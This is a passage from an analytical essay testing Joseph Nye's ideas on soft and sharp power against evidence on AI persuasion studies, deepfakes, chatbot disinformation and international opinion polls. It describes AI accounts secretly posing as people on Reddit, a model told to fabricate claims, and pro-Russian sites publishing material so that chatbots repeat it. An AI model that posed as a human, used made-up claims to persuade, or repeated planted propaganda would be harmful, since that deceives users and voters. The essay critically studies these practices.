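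Persuading people about real candidates is a harder test than persuading them about policy issues. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

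*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, which neither of the other two experiments did. The study randomly assigned participants to a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and most had time to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead in points |
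|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | 8 paid hours of research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool built around the AI | 4.1 |

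The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This matters for covert operations because an AI posing as an ordinary person has to write like one, and so loses that advantage. It would still match a coached champion debater, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

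Nye worried about deception, but lying adds little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Asking for facts also made one version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62 percent of its claims accurate compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Audiences did not notice false claims in the 2026 study, where the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. So a government gains nothing by lying through a chatbot when it has a good case, but it faces no immediate penalty for lying when its case is bad.

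The results also cast some doubt on Nye's 2018 worry about micro-targeting. Giving the models personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these studies tested whether an argument is more persuasive when an AI tailors it to the person. They did not test the effect of choosing who sees an advertisement, which the evidence on voter suppression in 2016 suggests can matter.

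### From the experiment to the field

Participants in these studies had agreed to talk, and those in the study of three elections also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics. Conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes, a long time to argue about policy with a stranger without being paid.

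The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of these two limits. Suppose an operation contacts a million people and 1 percent of them complete a conversation. If those people respond like the participants in the study, average opinion among the million moves by about 0.13 points at first and by about 0.02 points some months later. The operation would gain more by raising the completion rate than by building a more persuasive model. It could also hold its conversations in the last week before a vote, when the effect would have little time to fade. A version of Nye's worry about timing therefore applies even without a deepfake.

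How AI conversations affect people's actions is harder to predict than how they affect opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that such conversations had sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions. In the study with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations, the kind that changes opinions most, were less effective at producing political action.

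The closest thing to a field test of hidden AI personas was an unethical experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. For several months up to early 2025, they ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling the forum's users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, sometimes posing as a rape survivor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A draft paper reported that the accounts changed minds at three to six times the human rate, but the researchers dropped plans to publish after the users protested. People on that forum have asked for counterarguments, so the rate would surely be lower elsewhere. The experiment does show that AI accounts could pass as people for months in front of an unusually argumentative audience.

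### Late deepfakes and slow detection

Slovakia came closest to Nye's 2019 scenario. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about buying votes. Slovak law restricts campaigning just before a vote, which made it harder to respond. Šimečka's party lost by about five points. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argued in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that nobody can attribute the defeat to the recording, since many Slovak voters already distrusted the media and politicians had spread pro-Russian stories for years. Five points is also a large margin for one audio clip to cause. The case does not refute Nye, who said only that a late fake might alter a result. That danger is greatest in much closer races.

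Nye wrote in 2018 that foreign actors may do less harm than "the damage we do to ourselves". Deepfakes in American politics have often come from Americans. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was responsible for the Biden call. In October 2025, early in the 2026 midterm campaign, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. It used words he had really said to a reporter, and a small notice disclosed the use of AI.

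Nye's pessimism about detection has been justified so far. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test collections. Watermarks and similar markers work only if platforms display them. When The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube disclosed its origin to viewers, in the video's description.

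Better labels might not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it takes a political side. If both results hold up, a useful label would name the sponsor as well as the technology, as Nye's openness condition requires.

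Nye's hope that AI would help the defence has some support, since chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy beliefs as well as into them. But defenders, like attackers, have trouble getting people to sit through the conversation.

### Propaganda written for machines

A state can also reach people through chatbots built by others, by publishing material for the chatbots to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

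Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. Five percent of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning. Some of the gap arises because NewsGuard included prompts that assumed a false story was true or asked for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues think that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources haven't covered the subject. If they are right, the danger is small for widely covered stories and larger for obscure ones, such as a rumour about a local candidate.

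This technique works like the KGB's New Delhi letter, except that a chatbot is now the more trusted outlet that repeats the story, and the reader may never see where the story began.

### Four cases for the voluntariness test

An AI-made video that a foreign ministry publishes under its own name and labels as AI-made is soft power for the same reason that an honest RT broadcast is. But a labelled video of a massacre that never took place can still deceive, because viewers may take it for a reconstruction of a real event. And if other accounts repost the video without the label or the ministry's name, people who see the reposts lack the information that made the original viewers' choice free.

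A network of hidden AI personas fails the test outright, even if every post is true, because its readers are wrong about who is speaking and how many people there are. Someone who sees forty accounts complain about a video game will reasonably infer that many players dislike it. That inference used to be fairly safe, because writing as forty people took forty times as much work as writing as one.

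A state-aligned chatbot that avoids banned subjects is harder to classify as soft or sharp power. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, it declined to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users knew the company was Chinese and could see from the refusal that something was missing, so they could look elsewhere. A fluent history of modern Beijing that skipped 1989 would be worse, because it would mislead readers as a censored journal archive does. By Nye's test, it would be sharp power if the omission was deliberate. The test therefore favours open refusal over hidden omission, which seems right, although a government that wants to be liked will prefer to hide the omission.

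The last case involves no deceiver. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported a nonprofit's test of seven chatbots before the midterms. In October, 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. (Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the nonprofit reported similar results on the public website.) A voter who misses a deadline because of such an answer loses as much as one tricked into staying home by a Russian advertisement. But nobody intended the error, so it is not an exercise of power in Nye's sense, which is the ability to get the outcomes one wants. If a foreign government had planted the wrong deadline on websites that the chatbot reads, the same answer would be sharp power.

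## How deception affects a country's attraction

A government that deceives a foreign public, whether through a planted letter or a planted web page, runs the risk that the public will find out. Nye thought this risk made deception a bad bargain for any state that wants others to like it. His argument, which he made in his 2018 article on sharp power and again in the 2019 Hoover Institution essay, rests on four claims:

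1. Sharp power damages the attraction of the democracies it targets.
2. It adds little to the attraction of the state that uses it, and exposure can reduce that attraction.
3. Russia can accept this cost because it mainly wants to play the spoiler. China cannot, because it also needs other countries to like it.
4. Democracies draw much of their attraction from an open civil society, so they have the most to lose if they copy covert methods or close themselves off.

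### China's return on its money

President Hu Jintao told the Communist Party congress in 2007 that China needed more soft power, and the government has since spent heavily on broadcasting, exchange programmes and Confucius Institutes. David Shambaugh, a China specialist at George Washington University, estimated the spending at $10 billion a year. Nye called the return "minimal" in 2018 and "modest" in 2019. Both times he cited the Soft Power 30, an index that Portland's *The Soft Power 30 Report 2016* (2016) says combines more than 75 metrics. China ranked 25th of the 30 listed countries and later 27th, and Russia ranked one place lower each time.

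A low rank does not show that deception was the cause. Nye had two other explanations, neither involving deception, which he once gave to China's foreign minister. In a spring 2025 interview with Harvard Kennedy School, he recalled a private dinner at which the minister asked him how China could increase its soft power. Nye told him to settle China's territorial disputes, since a Confucius Institute in New Delhi does no good while Chinese soldiers are killing Indian soldiers on the border. He also told him to loosen the party's control of civil society, so that an artist like Ai Weiwei does not end up in jail or exile.

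### Australia

Nye used China's experience in Australia to show that an authoritarian state can lose some of its attraction when its deception is exposed. In January 2018 he wrote that Australians' approval of China had been growing until alarming reports of its meddling in their politics "set it back considerably". Many of the reports were about wealthy Chinese donors with links to Australian politicians.

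The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has asked Australians since 2006 how much they trust various countries to act responsibly in the world. These figures come from Lowy Institute's *Trust in China* (2026) and from Lyons-Jones (2026), in *Lowy Institute Poll 2026*:

| Year | Trust China | Trust the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 59% | 83% |
| 2017 | 54% | 61% |
| 2018 | 52% | 55% |
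| 2019 | 32% | 52% |
| 2022 | 12% | 65% |
| 2024 | 17% | 56% |
| 2026 | 28% | 31% |

Nye was wrong on this measure when he wrote his article. Trust in China had not been growing, and it had barely fallen two months later, in March 2018. That month, 82 percent of Australians saw China as more of an economic partner than a military threat, up three points from 2017, according to *The Lowy Institute Poll 2018* (Oliver 2018). Almost as many Australians worried about American influence on their politics (58 percent) as about Chinese influence (63 percent).

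A year later, trust in China fell by 20 points. Lowy Institute (2019) suggested that the continuing debate about interference may have been an important factor. The share of Australians who called foreign interference a critical threat had risen from 41 to 49 percent. The timing supports Nye's argument, because the dispute over Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 had not yet begun. That dispute probably explains more of the later fall. By 2021 China had restricted billions of dollars of Australian exports, and only 34 percent of Australians still saw it as more of an economic partner, the South China Morning Post reported. The restrictions were hard power, which China used openly.

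The Lowy Institute's *Foreign influence in Australian politics* (2022) gives Nye some further support. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Australians concerned about Chinese influence rose from 63 to 86 percent, while the share concerned about American influence fell from 58 to 54 percent. So Australians were not simply becoming more suspicious of foreigners in general.

Australians' trust in China has more than doubled since 2022, although it remains far below its 2018 level. Yet they still worry about interference. Lyons-Jones found that 56 percent called it a critical threat in 2026, more than in 2018 or 2019. *What Australians think about China and the US* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) found that Australians' reassessment of the United States had not eased their security concerns about China. People can apparently come to trust a country more while suspecting it of interference,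 which makes China's two aims somewhat easier to combine than Nye thought.

### Operations that nobody discovers

A covert operation can hurt a country's reputation only if people find out about it. If the radio stations that China Radio International covertly backed made their listeners fonder of China, pollsters would have recorded this as attraction until someone discovered who was behind the stations. Successful deception can therefore raise a country's poll ratings, and Nye could cite only cases that had been exposed.

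In *Forget Hearts and Minds*, Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig (2018) proposed replacing opinion polls with counts of censorship and manipulation cases. They reasoned that Beijing and Moscow were unlikely to keep wasting growing sums on trying to be liked. In 2017, for example, the Dalai Lama gave the commencement address at the University of California, San Diego. A few months later, a branch of China's education ministry stopped accepting scholarship applications from Chinese students to study there. A poll about China's image would not measure this, but administrators at other universities would probably notice.

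A count is flawed too, because it misses the invitations that nervous universities never send, and it measures how often a government applies pressure more than what the pressure achieves. The argument about wasted money is also weak, because governments often keep funding programmes that fail. Hu's speech and the foreign minister's dinner suggest that China wanted to be liked as well as to silence its critics.

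Some of the damage to China can be measured without polls. The British Council's *Trends in soft power 2020–2025* reports that the Confucius Institute network shrank from 990 locations to 459 after international pressure and concerns about academic freedom. (This count is presumably broader than the 500 institutes Nye mentioned.) China lost these places to attract people partly because others thought it was using them for control.

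### When democracies deceive

Nye warned democracies that covert information programmes "will not stay covert for long" and would undercut their soft power once revealed. He cited the disclosure of the CIA's cultural operations. But the CIA began backing the Congress for Cultural Freedom in 1950, and the press did not expose the link until 1966 and 1967. An official could reasonably regard more than fifteen years of secrecy as a success. The exposure also came during the Vietnam War, which was making the United States unpopular anyway, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the exposure itself reduced the country's appeal.

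In a more recent case, reported by Reuters in June 2024, the US military used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid-19 vaccine. This was sharp power even by Nye's narrow definition, and it too stayed secret for several years. The Philippines is an American ally, so the operation risked the kind of trust Nye wanted to protect.

These cases suggest that Nye was too confident that secrets come out quickly. But his advice does not depend on speed, because a democracy with a free press has to expect exposure eventually and has more trust to lose than Russia does.

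### How people saw the three countries in 2026

Nye's argument assumes that democracies start with an advantage in attraction, but the United States has largely lost that advantage. In the 20 countries that Pew Research Center has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2026, according to its *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026). Of the 36 countries and territories surveyed in 2026, 25 viewed China more favourably and six viewed the United States more favourably, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Pew conducted the interviews between February and May, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

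The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the research firm Nira Data and the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, scores countries from −100 to +100 percent by how positively people see them. The 2025 scores below come from ScienceBlog (2025) and the others from Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026).

| Year of survey | United States | China | Russia |
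|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −5% | +14% | −9% |
| 2026 | −16% | +7% | −11% |

The American score had been +22 percent in 2024. In the latest year, China's score on the index fell, while Pew found that views of China were improving. The two surveys cover different countries, and the index covers far more, with a sample of about 94,000 people in 98 countries (Aris 2026, *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China*).

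Some of those countries restrict their media, and Democracy Without Borders (2026) warns that favourable answers there may reflect what the state allows people to hear. The warning is about how people rate democracy at home, but it could apply equally to their view of China. A good opinion of China that depends on censorship would raise the country's score even though it fails Nye's voluntariness test.

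Russia's scores fit Nye's picture of a spoiler. Russia overtook the United States in 2026 because the American score fell faster than its own. It is much less clear that Russian deception contributed to the American decline. The Cyprus Mail report points to American tariffs, threats to take Greenland, cuts in aid to Ukraine and the war with Iran.

China is a harder case for Nye's argument. Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026) found that China has become more popular even though people still worry about its respect for personal freedoms, possible conflict with its neighbours and interference in other countries. But many people now suspect the United States of interference too. In Pew findings that Hiru News republished, a median of 75 percent of people in 17 middle-income countries said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs. Suspicion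 of interference does less damage to a country's attraction when people also suspect its main competitor.

None of these surveys measures whether a country gets what it wants. Only 31 percent of Australians trusted the United States in 2026, yet 73 percent thought the alliance was important for their security. While 61 percent saw China as more of an economic partner than a security threat, 62 percent thought it was likely to become a military threat within 20 years. The Australian government could hardly base a change of policy on these numbers.

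Opinion can still limit what governments do. In the Harvard interview, Nye compared the two American wars against Iraq. George H. W. Bush won a United Nations resolution and the support of the Arab League, while George W. Bush won neither. The younger Bush's forces quickly destroyed Saddam Hussein's army, but Nye thought the United States lacked the soft power it then needed to govern the country. The contrast is suggestive, but the first war's more limited aim also made it easier to support.

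### Nye's last statements on American soft power

In his final column, *The Future of American Soft Power* (Social Europe, 2025), Nye blamed the decline of American soft power on the American government, not on Beijing or Moscow. The column appeared about two weeks after his death on 6 May. He wrote that Donald Trump was the first president to reject the idea that soft power has any value in foreign policy. His examples included the coercion of Denmark and Canada, tariffs on friendly countries, the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development and the silencing of Voice of America.

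Nye thought that soft power moves in cycles. In his account, America's attraction was high in the 1950s, fell during the Vietnam War, recovered under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, fell again after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and rose under Barack Obama. It dipped in Donald Trump's first term and recovered somewhat under Joe Biden. Nye told Harvard Kennedy School that the country was in "another downturn" and suspected this would be clear within a year, and Pew's 2026 figures confirmed the downturn.

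Nye was more hopeful about the long run because of civil society. Protesters in other countries who opposed the Vietnam War sang "We Shall Overcome", an American civil rights anthem, and Iraq War protesters still wanted to study at Harvard. But in his column he asked whether America's cultural appeal would survive four years of government decline, and warned that lost trust is hard to restore.

The Australian figures support both his hope and his warning. Trust in the United States recovered after Trump's first term, but only to 65 percent, compared with 83 percent in 2011. The speed of the latest fall also casts doubt on the idea that civil society produces much of America's attraction, because American universities and films changed far less between 2024 and 2026 than the country's ratings did. However, people asked about "the United States" may think mainly of its president. A survey with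 separate questions about the government, the universities and the films would test this better.

### Separating deception from policy

Nye wrote in 2019 that Russia's 2016 campaign had "successfully undercut American soft power". Australians' trust in the United States did fall after that election, but they also had little confidence in the new president. Trust had recovered by 2022 even though Russian influence operations had not stopped, which weakens Nye's claim. Changes of president and policy fit the timing better than foreign deception does.

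Polls like these cannot rule out a smaller effect, because everyone in a country experiences the same policies and much the same news. Researchers could test for one with an experiment that describes a documented influence operation to a random half of survey respondents, then compares the two halves' opinions of the state behind it and of the country it targeted. This would measure how much exposure damages a state's attraction, but not what the state gains from operations that stay hidden.

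### Li's objection and the charge of complacency

In *The Rise and Fall of Soft Power*, Eric X. Li (2018), a venture capitalist and political scientist in Shanghai, argued that events had made Nye's concept outdated. He wrote that many countries had adopted liberal democracy after the Cold War with poor results, and that confidence in its appeal had led the West into wars in Iraq and Libya. He held that soft power is always an extension of hard power, since few countries would want to imitate a poor and weak America, even if it were liberal. He also called soft power fragile. The West cheered when social media helped protesters in Cairo and Kyiv, but not when Russia used the same tools against the West.

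Nye answered this kind of criticism in 2020. He said that populist governments neglected soft power because they were impatient, not because it mattered less, and noted that China had kept investing in it. Li had predicted a revival of soft power, led by China and free of ideology. He described China's offer as a chance for other countries to trade and build infrastructure without wanting what China wants. The 2026 polls support that prediction more than Nye might have expected, and the steep fall in America's ratings supports Li's point about fragility. But offering roads and loans is largely payment, which Nye counted as hard power, and he thought the high interest rates and harsh terms often put people off.

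Walker and his colleagues complained instead that trust in openness had left democracies complacent. In *A Full-Spectrum Response to Sharp Power*, Walker and Ludwig (2021) wrote that policymakers had "grossly underestimated" the authoritarian powers' determination and their capacity to reshape international norms and institutions. At a Pacific Council event, Shanthi Kalathil described the mood after the Cold War as "we won, so let's pack it in". She was talking about the closure of the US Information Agency, which ran American public diplomacy, in the late 1990s. Nye agreed that closing it had been a mistake.

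The two sides agree more than this suggests. Like Nye, Walker and Ludwig call civil society a crucial advantage of democracies, and Nye wanted governments to expose and deter covert operations. Nye does look complacent in his 2018 article when he writes that democracies "have little to fear in open competition with autocracies for soft power". Eight years later, the United States was losing that competition in most of the places Pew surveyed. But a tougher defence against Chinese and Russian sharp power would not have prevented US tariffs on allies or threats to take Greenland.
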